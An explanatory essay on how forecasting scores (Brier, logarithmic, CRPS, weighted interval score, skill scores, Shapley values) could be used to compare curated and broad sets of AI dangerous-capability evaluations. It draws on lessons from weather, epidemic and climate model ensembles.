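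No rule for combining results can reveal a capability that none of the tests covers. If a model could help someone design a new toxin, and every test concerned software, the chance of missing the danger would be the same with three tests as with three hundred. Adding tests reduces that chance only if at least one of the new tests covers the capability.

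## How forecasters score accuracy, and how evaluations could be scored

To tell whether a few vetted tests miss fewer dangerous models than many varied ones, evaluators need track records for both. Forecasters in other fields keep such records and have standard ways of scoring them. Meteorologists have had a standard score since 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed one for forecasts stated as probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how researchers in the 1970s developed such scores into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

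### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose an assessor states a probability p that an AI model has some dangerous capability. The outcome y is 1 if later evidence shows that the model has it, and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average squared error over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

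Squaring the error gives the assessor a reason to be honest. If the assessor believes that the probability is b but states p, the expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

This is lowest when p equals b. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

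The absolute error isn't a proper score, though it looks just as sensible as the squared error. Its expected value is b + p(1 − 2b), which is lowest at p = 0 whenever b is below one half. An assessor who thought a model had a 30% chance of being dangerous would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 0%.

Even under a proper score, a prize can give forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) draws on football prediction tournaments that mathematicians at the University of York have run for years. When only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place have a reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe, since a gamble is their best hope of winning. Teams could do the same if a regulator promised to adopt whichever set of AI evaluations scored best. Collecting all the forecasts before any outcome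 is known would at least stop teams from adjusting their forecasts to the standings.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for different reasons. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ the probability stated, fₖ the share of cases in the group where the event happened, and f the share over all N cases. Then

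Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the calibration error, which weather forecasters call reliability. It is zero if the event happens in 20% of the cases given a 20% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. The second term is resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. It is subtracted because higher resolution lowers the score. The third term is uncertainty, which depends only on how common the event is.

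Suppose an assessor gives ten models a 20% chance of being dangerous and another ten a 70% chance. One of the first ten and five of the second ten turn out to be dangerous, so f is 0.3. The calibration error is half of (0.2 − 0.1)² plus half of (0.7 − 0.5)², or 0.025. Resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.21. The Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.195.

Someone who gives every case the overall rate, here 30%, gets a score equal to the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this score as the benchmark for a useful forecast. To beat it, a forecast needs more resolution than calibration error, and the assessor in the example has only slightly more.

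Calibration is easier to repair than resolution. Once the assessor knows the record, they can say 10% where they used to say 20%, and 50% where they used to say 70%. That would have lowered the score to 0.17. But they would need better tests, not different percentages, to tell the five dangerous models in the second group from the five harmless ones, so resolution is the part of the score that is most informative about a set of evaluations. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that other strictly proper scores split in a similar way.

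The split needs many outcomes. If every forecast has its own group, resolution always equals uncertainty and the calibration error equals the whole Brier score, whatever the forecaster's real strengths.

### The logarithmic score and the cost of mistakes

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, it is

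logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who gave the actual outcome an 80% probability scores 0.22, and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6. A forecaster who called it impossible gets an infinitely bad score for their whole record.

The two scores differ most for small probabilities. If the true chance of danger is 55%, a forecaster who says 50% adds 0.0025 to their expected Brier penalty. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 6% adds the same amount. On the logarithmic score, the second mistake adds nearly twelve times as large a penalty as the first. The logarithmic score seems closer to what matters for severe harms, because a developer might release a model with a 1% chance of a dangerous capability and withhold one with a 6% chance.

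Proper scores also have a direct connection to alarms. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever the stated probability is above a threshold t. The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake:

t = cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t is 0.2. A forecast can be scored by adding up its penalties over every threshold from 0 to 1, with a penalty of t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. Gneiting and Raftery, building on a 1989 result by Mark Schervish, explain that weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score. Weighting each by 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasises those near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score. Either score therefore summarises accuracy for people who differ in how they weigh misses against false alarms. A developer with a single known threshold should also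 count the mistakes at that threshold.

### Scoring forecasts of a quantity

Some forecasts concern an amount, such as the length of cyber task that next year's best model will complete. The forecaster can state a whole distribution, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares it with the result. Let F(x) be the stated probability that the result will be x or less, and y the actual result. Then

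CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each value x, the forecast implies a probability for the yes-or-no question "will the result be x or less?". The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these questions. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 4 hours and 8 hours, and the answer is 8. Between 4 and 8, F is 0.5 where it should be 0, so the squared error is 0.25 over a range of 4 hours, and the CRPS is 1 hour. Someone who had said "6 hours" with certainty would score 2 hours, since for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error.

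During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasting teams reported intervals instead of full distributions. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score these. For an interval from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

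A wide interval costs something even if it contains the result. A narrow one costs less, but a miss is expensive. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the error of the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ]/(K + ½)

With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score comes close to the CRPS. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters both expect a task length of 10 hours, but one gives an 80% interval from 4 to 20 hours and the other gives one from 8 to 12. If the result is 11 hours, the first forecaster scores 1.4 and the second scores 0.6, so the one with the narrower interval does better. If the result is 26 hours, they score 10.4 and 14.9, so the one with the wider interval does better.

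The WIS rewards a forecast for being close to the outcome, which the logarithmic score doesn't. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. F does better on the logarithmic score because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. G does better on the WIS, scoring 87.8 against F's 103.9, where lower is better. If the count is the number of hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the worst 5% of cases would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G was more useful. Someone planning defences against AI-assisted attacks would probably also prefer the closer forecast.

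Interval coverage is a simpler check. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* counts how often the result fell inside the stated 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. A forecaster whose 95% intervals contain the result only 60% of the time is overconfident. But good coverage isn't enough, because anyone can reach 95% by giving an extremely wide interval nineteen times out of twenty and one that can't contain the result the twentieth. The high coverage in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* is therefore impressive only if the intervals were narrow.

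### Skill relative to a baseline

A Brier score of 0.10 is poor if only 2% of models are dangerous and good if half of them are. Forecasters therefore compare a score with that of a simple baseline. If lower is better and a perfect score is zero,

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score/baseline's score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline and negative for one who does worse. The assessor with the twenty models has a skill of 1 − 0.195/0.21, or about 0.07.

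*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) recommends skill scores because they are easier to interpret than raw scores, but it excludes the logarithmic score. One problem is that the logarithmic score for a forecast of a quantity depends on the unit. Switching from hours to minutes adds about 4.1 to every forecaster's score, which changes the ratio between scores even though the forecasts are the same. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are also generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

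A skill score depends heavily on the baseline. Weather forecasters often use the historical average, but that is too easy to beat when capabilities are rising, as they are in AI. Suppose that 40% of last year's models had some capability and 70% of this year's do. A forecaster who says 70% for every new model has a Brier score of 0.21, while predicting last year's rate gives 0.30. Measured against that baseline, the forecaster has a skill of 0.3, even though they cannot tell one model from another. A fair baseline would include the trend, for instance by predicting capability from release date and computing power alone. *Evaluating model performance* (Suckling and Thompson, 2014) reports a similar result for temperature forecasts up to ten years ahead. Large climate models beat a fixed historical average but did about as well as a simple statistical model based on past temperature changes.

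Pooling different fields can also create false skill. If 80% of models are dangerous in one field and 10% in another, a forecaster who knows only these two rates has a skill of 0.49 against a baseline of the overall rate, 45%. Using a separate baseline for each field fixes this.

Average scores are also hard to compare when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose ensemble A forecasts ten easy cases with an average score of 0.05 and ten hard ones with an average of 0.25, while ensemble B forecasts only the hard cases and averages 0.20. A's overall average of 0.15 looks better than B's, but B did better on the hard cases, the only ones both forecast. Epidemic forecasters solve this with pairwise comparison. For each pair, they divide one forecaster's average score by the other's, using only shared questions, which gives B a ratio of 0.8 to A. A forecaster's relative skill is the geometric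 mean of its ratios to all the others, usually divided by the same figure for the baseline, so that a value below 1 means better than the baseline. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* uses this method because ensembles that forecast during quiet periods of the pandemic would otherwise have looked too good.

Evaluators would also need pairwise comparison, since many tests did not exist when older models came out. But *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) cautions that without shared questions, the method implicitly estimates how a forecaster would have done on questions they never answered.

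### What each member adds

Scoring members one at a time can mislead anyone deciding which to keep. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, propose two measures of what a member adds to an ensemble. The simpler one removes the member and records how much worse the ensemble becomes. The other uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings among its players. It records the gain from adding the member to every possible smaller group and averages these gains. For an ensemble of n members, with lower scores better,

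φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/((n − 1)!(n − 1))] × [score of S − score of S with i added]

where the sum covers every group S that has at least one member and excludes i, and s is the number of members in S. The factorials give each group size the same total weight.

Suppose a model can complete cyber tasks that take 10 hours, and three tests give estimates of 7, 8 and 14 hours. The average estimate is 9.67 hours, with a squared error of 0.11.

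| Test's estimate | Its own squared error | Loss from leaving it out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 9 | 0.89 | 3.82 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 0.14 | 4.51 |
| 14 hours | 16 | 6.14 | 6.01 |

The third test is the least accurate, but it contributes the most on both measures because it is the only one that overestimates. Removing the second test, which is the most accurate, changes almost nothing because the other two results, 7 and 14, average 10.5. The second test still has a higher Shapley value than the first because it helps more in small groups.

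Kim and colleagues found a case of this in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts for a week in December 2021. One model had a WIS of 123.4, against 20.4 for a much better one, but it contributed more than any other member of the ensemble because it overestimated deaths while all the others underestimated them. But among ten models that forecast deaths across the United States over two years, the more accurate ones usually contributed more. Only two of the ten had negative Shapley values, but five made the full ensemble slightly worse when judged by leaving them out, since it is harder for a model to add something when the other nine are already included.

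Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026) have since released software, *modelimportance*, that calculates both measures. Applying the measures to AI evaluations would take some care. If two tests are near copies, leaving out either one does no harm, so a curator who relied on that result might drop both. Shapley values avoid this by splitting the credit between them, but fifty tests form about a million billion groups, too many to check, so evaluators would have to sample them. A test that errs upward improves an average only while the other tests err downward. In an alarm that any single test can trigger, it would just cause false alarms.

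### A procedure for comparing the two kinds of set

A limited search found no published study that scores a curated set and a broad ensemble of AI evaluations against the same later outcomes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) comes close to supplying the evaluation results such a study needs. It collected and released the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, but it compared the benchmarks only with one another, not with later outcomes. Forecasters' methods suggest how to run the full comparison.

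The organisers would first write down the outcomes, the dates and both sets of tests. An outcome might be that, within a year, a controlled trial finds that novices succeed at a laboratory task at least twice as often with the model as without it. The outcome must not be a test in either set, because that set would then be predicting its own result. The organisers should also fix the prompts and tools, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, performance depends heavily on the prompt and examples used. Both sets should have the same budget. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* is a precedent. It scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS) and interval coverage, and compared them with three baselines.

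The plan should also specify the scores. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) compared an influenza ensemble with smaller ensembles made from the same models. The larger ensemble was 47% better at predicting hospital admissions but 22% worse at predicting whether admissions would rise or fall. An organiser who chose the score afterwards could have reported that the larger ensemble was better or that it was worse.

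Next, each set's test results have to become probabilities. One way is to put the results on a common scale, average them into a single number x for each AI model, and fit a logistic curve to earlier models with known outcomes:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx))

Each set then has two fitted numbers, a and b, so the broad ensemble doesn't gain an unfair advantage from having more tests to adjust.

Weather researchers have faced the same problem with forecasting models that give a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) converts every model's output into probabilities by the same method and then calculates the CRPS. The method finds the distributions that best fit the outcomes, and its only constraint is that a higher output never leads to a lower forecast. Only the order of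 the outputs matters, so the method would treat a percentage score and a task length in hours alike. For a leading European weather model, the resulting score closely matched the score of the forecasting centre's full ensemble.

Gneiting and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same outcomes that they scored, though they note that past data would also work. This makes little difference with thousands of weather forecasts, but with only a few AI models it could badly distort the scores. Suppose two out of five models are dangerous. A test that ranks the five at random has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the two dangerous ones highest, and the fitted conversion would then give it a perfect score. Among twenty independent random tests, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score is 88%. Fitting the conversion on earlier models and scoring it only on later ones avoids this problem.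 If curators look at outcomes when choosing the curated set, that set also needs to be chosen using earlier models and scored only on later ones.

Finally, the organisers score both sets on the same later outcomes and report how much of the difference could be luck. Scoring many random sets of the same size as the vetted one would also help. If the random sets did just as well, the vetting added nothing, and any advantage over the broad ensemble came from something else, such as running each test more thoroughly.

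### An example with five models

Suppose two of five later models, A and D, turn out to be dangerous. The figures are invented, and lower is better for both scores.

| Model | Outcome | Curated forecast | Broad forecast | Squared error, curated | Squared error, broad | Logarithmic score, curated | Logarithmic score, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
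| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| D | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.365 | 0.392 |

The two sets have the same Brier score. Giving every model a 40% chance would score 0.24, so both have a skill of 0.55. The curated set does better on the logarithmic score because its more accurate forecasts for A, B, C and E outweigh its mistake on D.

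Setting the alarm threshold at 0.5 reverses the ranking. The broad ensemble flags only A and D, while the curated set misses D. A developer who relied on the curated set could therefore release D, even though that set has the better logarithmic score.

But a threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At 0.35, the curated set and the broad ensemble both catch the two dangerous models, but the broad ensemble also gives a false alarm for B. The broad ensemble makes fewer mistakes only at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. The curated set makes fewer from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 0.8, and elsewhere they tie. In this example, then, a developer who considers a miss between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the curated set.

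Averaging the two sets' forecasts lowers the Brier score to 0.100 and catches both dangers at 0.5. The average's logarithmic score is 0.367, slightly worse than the curated set's. Evaluators who can run both sets may not need to choose between them.

None of these differences is large enough to rule out luck. According to MacKay, if δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two forecasters' probabilities, the standard deviation of the difference between their Brier scores is at most δ/√N. Here δ is 0.18 and N is 5, so the limit is 0.08, which is nearly as large as the scores. The gap of 0.027 in the logarithmic score has a standard error of about 0.15. If model A had been harmless, the broad ensemble would have had the better logarithmic score, 0.473 against 0.642.

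### Few outcomes, related models and prevented harm

Telling two good forecasters apart takes a long record. In MacKay's example, the true probability of every event is 50% and a forecaster always says 60%. Over 100 questions, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities, and over 400 questions a 2% chance. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches and concludes that the win was probably luck, because a convincing margin would have been about 0.02. If two sets of evaluations differ as much as those in the table, it could take about 320 outcomes for a gap of 0.02 between their Brier scores to be twice its standard deviation, or 32 years at ten suitable outcomes a year.

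Organisers could get more outcomes by counting every version of every model, but these outcomes are not independent. Models from one company share training data and methods, so a set that is wrong about one version will probably be wrong about the next. Suppose a sample has five families of six models, and the score differences within a family have a correlation of 0.6. Each family then counts as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent cases, and the thirty models count as 7.5. Epidemic forecasters have a similar problem with neighbouring regions. Bracher and colleagues noted in 2020 that the most common test for comparing two forecasters had no widely accepted extension to related series. A cautious organiser would keep whole families out of the data used to fit the conversion rule, and would estimate uncertainty by resampling families instead of single models.

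Rare dangers make the Brier score almost useless for catching complacency. If 2 models in 100 are dangerous, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0200 and one who always says 2% scores 0.0196. On the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's record is infinitely bad and the second's is 0.098. MacKay describes another proper score intended for events such as earthquakes, in which higher is better:

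score = y ln p + 1 − p

In years without an earthquake, the forecaster loses only p, the probability they stated. When one happens, the forecaster also loses −ln p, which is 2.3 for someone who said one in ten and 13.8 for someone who said one in a million. A false alarm therefore leads to a small, predictable loss, and dismissing a real danger leads to a very large one. But no scoring rule can make up for a period in which the event never happens.

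The hardest obstacle is that warnings change what happens next. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a developer who sees a high probability of danger may add safeguards or cancel the release. If evaluations are scored on whether a harmful incident occurs, a correct warning that prevents one will look like a false alarm.

In the five-model example, suppose the developer follows the broad ensemble, adds safeguards to A and D, and prevents both incidents. All five outcomes are now 0. The broad ensemble's Brier score rises to 0.228 and the curated set's to 0.188, so the broad ensemble looks less accurate even though the developer used it to prevent both incidents. If the developer follows the curated set instead, the developer prevents only the incident with A. The curated set then scores 0.228 and the broad ensemble 0.148. In this example, whichever set the developer acts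 on looks less accurate than the other.

It is better for assessors to predict a model's capability than the harm it will do, and to measure that capability in a controlled trial on a version without the added safeguards. The developer can then act on a warning without changing the outcome being scored, though the trial cannot show whether anyone would have used the capability to do harm. Keeping one set's forecasts secret from the developer would also stop them from changing the outcome, but nobody should withhold a credible warning for the sake of a cleaner experiment. Assessors could also make their forecasts conditional, for instance on the developer releasing the model without new safeguards, and score only the cases where that happens. But those would mostly be models that had seemed harmless, so the scores would leave out the cases that matter most.

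## What weather and climate forecasting found about selecting models

Weather forecasters see new outcomes every day, and their warnings don't change the weather. So researchers have been able to score both a small selected group of weather models and a larger group against what happened.

Forecasters build ensembles in two ways. They can run a single model many times, each time from a slightly different estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Nobody can measure that state exactly, so the spread of the runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is. They can also pool the runs of several forecasting centres. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2006) explain in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the predictive skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* that the pooled runs also allow for uncertainty about how to build the model. Repeating one AI evaluation with different prompts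 resembles the single-model ensemble, because repetition will not expose a mistake in the evaluation's design. A broad ensemble of evaluations is more like the pool of several centres.

### Nine systems, four systems and one

Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012) made the comparison closest to the choice between few evaluations and many, in *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*. They used TIGGE, an archive of forecasts from nine centres around the world, including the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each centre's system consisted of 15 to 51 runs. The main tests covered the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics from December 2008 to February 2009. The researchers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to score forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up and 2 metres above the ground.

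The nine systems differed greatly in quality. The worst system's forecasts of upper-air temperature were more useful than historical averages for about five days, and the best system's for about 15. A pool of all nine significantly beat the best system, ECMWF's, only for the first two days, or two to three days for temperature near the ground. After that, the pool and ECMWF's system did not differ significantly through day nine, the last day that all nine systems covered.

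Hagedorn and colleagues then pooled only the four best systems that ran for 15 days, those of Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and ECMWF. This smaller pool significantly beat ECMWF's system alone over the whole 15 days, for both temperatures.

Dropping the five weaker systems also gave more weight to the best one, ECMWF. Every run counted equally, and ECMWF supplied 51 of the 248 runs in the large pool and 51 of the 117 in the small one, so its share rose from 21% to 44%. Some of the gain may have come from this extra weight rather than from removing systems that did harm, and a pool of all nine could also have given ECMWF more weight. The researchers describe selection as an extreme form of weighting. They also picked the four systems after seeing how all nine had performed that winter, and they scored the two pools on forecasts that started at different times of day.

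For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which reflects large-scale air flow, pooling the four systems gave better forecasts than ECMWF alone only on days 14 and 15. ECMWF's forecasts of this height already had little bias and about the right spread.

Leaving ECMWF's system out of the four-system pool worsened the score by roughly 5–15%, while leaving out any other centre's system had less effect. But the three other systems together were about as good as ECMWF's alone. A few good systems are therefore a reasonable substitute for someone who can't get the best one or can't tell which one it is.

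ECMWF could also improve its forecasts with less computing. Once a week it ran its current system for the same calendar day in each of the past 18 years, and these "reforecasts" showed what errors the system tended to make at each place and time of year. Hagedorn and colleagues used the reforecasts from the five nearest weeks, 90 past cases in all, to correct both the centre and the spread of each new forecast. They then averaged the result with a simpler correction based on the previous 30 days. The corrected single system was as good as the four-system pool and often better, and the reforecasts took about 13% as much computing as the regular forecasts.

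This comparison was somewhat unequal, because no other centre had reforecasts, so the pool could not be corrected in the same way. The main scores also relied on ECMWF's own reconstruction of past weather, which might favour its system. Checks against an American reconstruction and readings from 250 European weather stations supported the same overall conclusions.

### When a worse system improves a forecast

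A pool can beat its best member even if that member is consistently the best. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, explains this with a simple model from his work with Liniger and others. An observed temperature x consists of a predictable part μ, such as the effect of unusually warm seas, and unpredictable noise εₓ:

x = μ + εₓ

A run from a forecasting system has the form

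f = μ + ε_β + ε_i

where ε_β is an error common to all of that system's runs and ε_i differs from run to run. A system is overconfident if its runs vary less than the real outcomes do, while all of them centre on the wrong value. Pooling several such systems cancels part of their separate ε_β errors. It also widens the spread, which makes the forecast's stated uncertainty more honest.

The size of the benefit can be worked out for a simple case. The CRPS equals the average distance between a random run and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random runs. Suppose that the noise has a variance of 1, each system's common error has variance b², and its runs have variance s² around their centre. If all of these are independent and normally distributed, and each of k systems supplies many runs, then

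expected CRPS = [√(2(1 + b² + s²)) − s/k − (1 − 1/k)√(b² + s²)]/√π

The table uses b² = s² = 0.5 for the overconfident systems. The predictable part has a variance of 1 wherever a result depends on it.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One overconfident system | 0.73 |
| Two overconfident systems | 0.65 |
| Four overconfident systems | 0.61 |
| Four overconfident systems whose common errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.66 |
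| One overconfident system, corrected using its past errors | 0.65 |
| One reliable system (b² = 0, s² = 1) | 0.56 |

A second system can help even if it is clearly worse. If its common error has a variance of 1 instead of 0.5, it scores 0.86 alone, but pooling it with the first system gives a score of 0.68, better than the first system's 0.73. Pooling reliable systems that all centre on μ changes nothing, because they already give the same forecast.

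Weigel adds that a poor system helps only if it is poor because it is overconfident, not because it misses the predictable signal. A seasonal model that cannot simulate El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would make a group of models that can simulate it less accurate. This condition seems a little too strict, because a forecast with no signal can still improve an overconfident system. In the example, a forecast that just repeats the historical range of temperatures scores 0.80, where lower is better. Adding it to a reliable system worsens the score from 0.56 to 0.62, but adding it to one overconfident system improves the score from 0.73 to 0.66 because it widens the spread.

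Combining forecasts can help even when they are not overconfident. In *Comment on ‘Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill’*, Weigel and Bowler (2009) revisited the earlier finding and concluded, as quoted by Hagedorn and colleagues, that a combination of reliable forecasts can also beat the best of them. This can happen when each forecast captures a different part of the signal.

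The table also suggests why ECMWF's corrected system did so well. Correcting one overconfident system achieves about as much as pooling two systems, and slightly more than pooling four whose errors are correlated. However, the correction pulls the forecast towards the historical average, which discards some of the real signal that pooling can keep. Weigel reports that errors in real systems are often highly correlated, so a corrected single system is often at least as good as a pool. He treats the two methods as complementary.

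### Equal and unequal weights in seasonal forecasts

Seasonal forecasters have far fewer outcomes to learn from, since each year has only one summer. Weigel describes a test of two systems, from ECMWF and the UK Met Office, on 40 years of retrospective forecasts of summer temperature. Weights learned from all 40 years did better than equal weights, but weights learned from less than 20 years did worse, in line with the forecast combination puzzle.

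*Is unequal weighting significantly better than equal weighting for multi‐model forecasting?* (DelSole, Yang and Tippett, 2012) tested where any set of unequal weights would be significantly better than equal weights, using retrospective seasonal forecasts from five models. The test could not reject equal weights over 75% of the globe for temperature and 90% of the land for rainfall. This does not show that the models were equally good there, because the test treats a complete lack of skill as equal weighting, with every weight at zero, and a short record may hide real differences. But a forecaster would have had little basis for preferring one model to another in those places.

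Selection may still help when the purpose is narrow. According to an ECMWF assessment of seasonal forecasts, tasks such as predicting a country's wheat yield or malaria risk benefit from filtering or weighting models by their skill for the relevant region and variable.

### New methods with old errors

Forecasters can now consider including weather models that learn from past data instead of solving the equations of physics. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a model adds to a blend of forecasts. They compared three systems' temperature forecasts for 130 British sites from November 2024 to January 2025. The systems were the Met Office's detailed physics-based system for the UK and two from ECMWF, one based on physics and one on machine learning.

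The researchers split the score of a blend in the same way that Krogh and Vedelsby split the squared error:

CRPS of the blend = Σ wᵢCRPSᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight on system i, Cᵢⱼ measures how far apart the forecasts of systems i and j are, and the second sum counts each pair of systems once. In two-day forecasts, this diversity term reduced the score by about 12% for a blend of the Met Office system and ECMWF's machine-learned one, by 11% for the Met Office system and ECMWF's physics-based one, and by about 9% for the two ECMWF systems.

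The two ECMWF systems were the least diverse pair, even though they work in completely different ways. The machine-learned system was trained on a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with its physics-based model, so it may have picked up some of that model's errors. Two AI evaluations could be related in a similar way if, for example, one used multiple-choice questions and the other used open-ended tasks, but the same specialists' ideas about danger shaped both.

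The pair of ECMWF systems also gave the weakest blend, mostly because it lacked the Met Office system, which was the most accurate on the first four days. Average accuracy mattered more than diversity. A blend of all three systems did best, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The researchers set the weights by accuracy in the same months they used for scoring, so the advantage of the blends may be somewhat exaggerated.

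Weights can also vary with the situation. *MoWE* (Chakraborty, Maulik and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to weight several machine-learned weather models separately at each place and forecast length. The combined forecast beat the best single model, and beat simple averaging by a wide margin. Learning so many weights takes a huge archive of past weather, and AI evaluators have no comparable data.

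### One model, one vote

Climate scientists project warming over many decades, so they have to judge their models long before they can see which were right. Their main resource is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which collects simulations from research centres that follow common rules. The simplest way to combine the simulations is "one model, one vote", which gives every model equal weight.

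Nobody designed this collection as a sample. Climate scientists call it an "ensemble of opportunity", and Knutti, Furrer and colleagues discussed the consequences in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010). Weigel points out that its contents depend more on climate centres' budgets and priorities than on physical reasoning. In an earlier round of projections, the uncertainty range for two of three emissions scenarios depended heavily on which models analysts included. A broad ensemble of AI evaluations has the same weakness if evaluators take whatever benchmarks exist.

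Many of the models are also related. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, studied the latest CMIP generation, in which different models share predecessors, concepts and sometimes source code. Some centres submit several versions of one model under different names. The researchers grouped the models into families by comparing patterns in their simulations of past climate, then checked these groups against what they knew of each model's origins.

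Suppose three versions of one model give a warming of 5 °C, and two unrelated models give 3 °C and 2.5 °C. The median is 5 °C if each model counts once, but 3 °C if each family of related models counts once. Merrifield and colleagues found a smaller shift in real models' climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Counting each family once lowered the median by 0.43 °C and brought the range closer to that of the previous generation of models.

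Similar results do not always mean a shared origin, because good models may agree when they are all correct. An earlier version of the method used the same climate variables to judge both quality and independence, and critics worried that models would be given less weight as they improved and converged on reality. The developers responded by using separate variables for each. Removing AI evaluations because their scores agree could repeat the mistake. It would be better to look first at who built the tests and where the tasks came from.

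### Past fit and future accuracy

Climate models also differ in quality, but Weigel gives several reasons to be cautious about weighting them by how well they reproduce the observed climate. Modellers have already used the existing observations to adjust their models, so a good fit is weak evidence of quality. The ranking changes with the variable, region and measure of accuracy. Approximations that work now may fail in a warmer world, and processes that hardly matter today, such as some feedbacks in the carbon cycle, may become important. He cites several studies that found only a weak relation between a model's present-day performance and its projections.

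Poorly chosen weights can increase a forecast's error more than well-chosen weights reduce it. Suppose two models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. Equal weights give an error variance of 0.75. The best weights, two thirds on the better model and one third on the other, reduce it to 0.67. If an analyst mistakes the worse model for the better one, the same weights give 1.00. Weighting this way therefore beats equal weights on average only if the analyst identifies the better model more than three times out of four. Weigel concludes that equal weights may often be safer for long-range projections, unless there is a clear relation between what scientists can observe and what they want to predict.

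The latest generation of models challenged this advice. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, quoted in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, said that about 20% of them had a climate sensitivity of 5 °C or more. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* links the high values to more sophisticated treatment of ice, water and clouds. Making one part of a model more realistic can therefore make the model less accurate overall.

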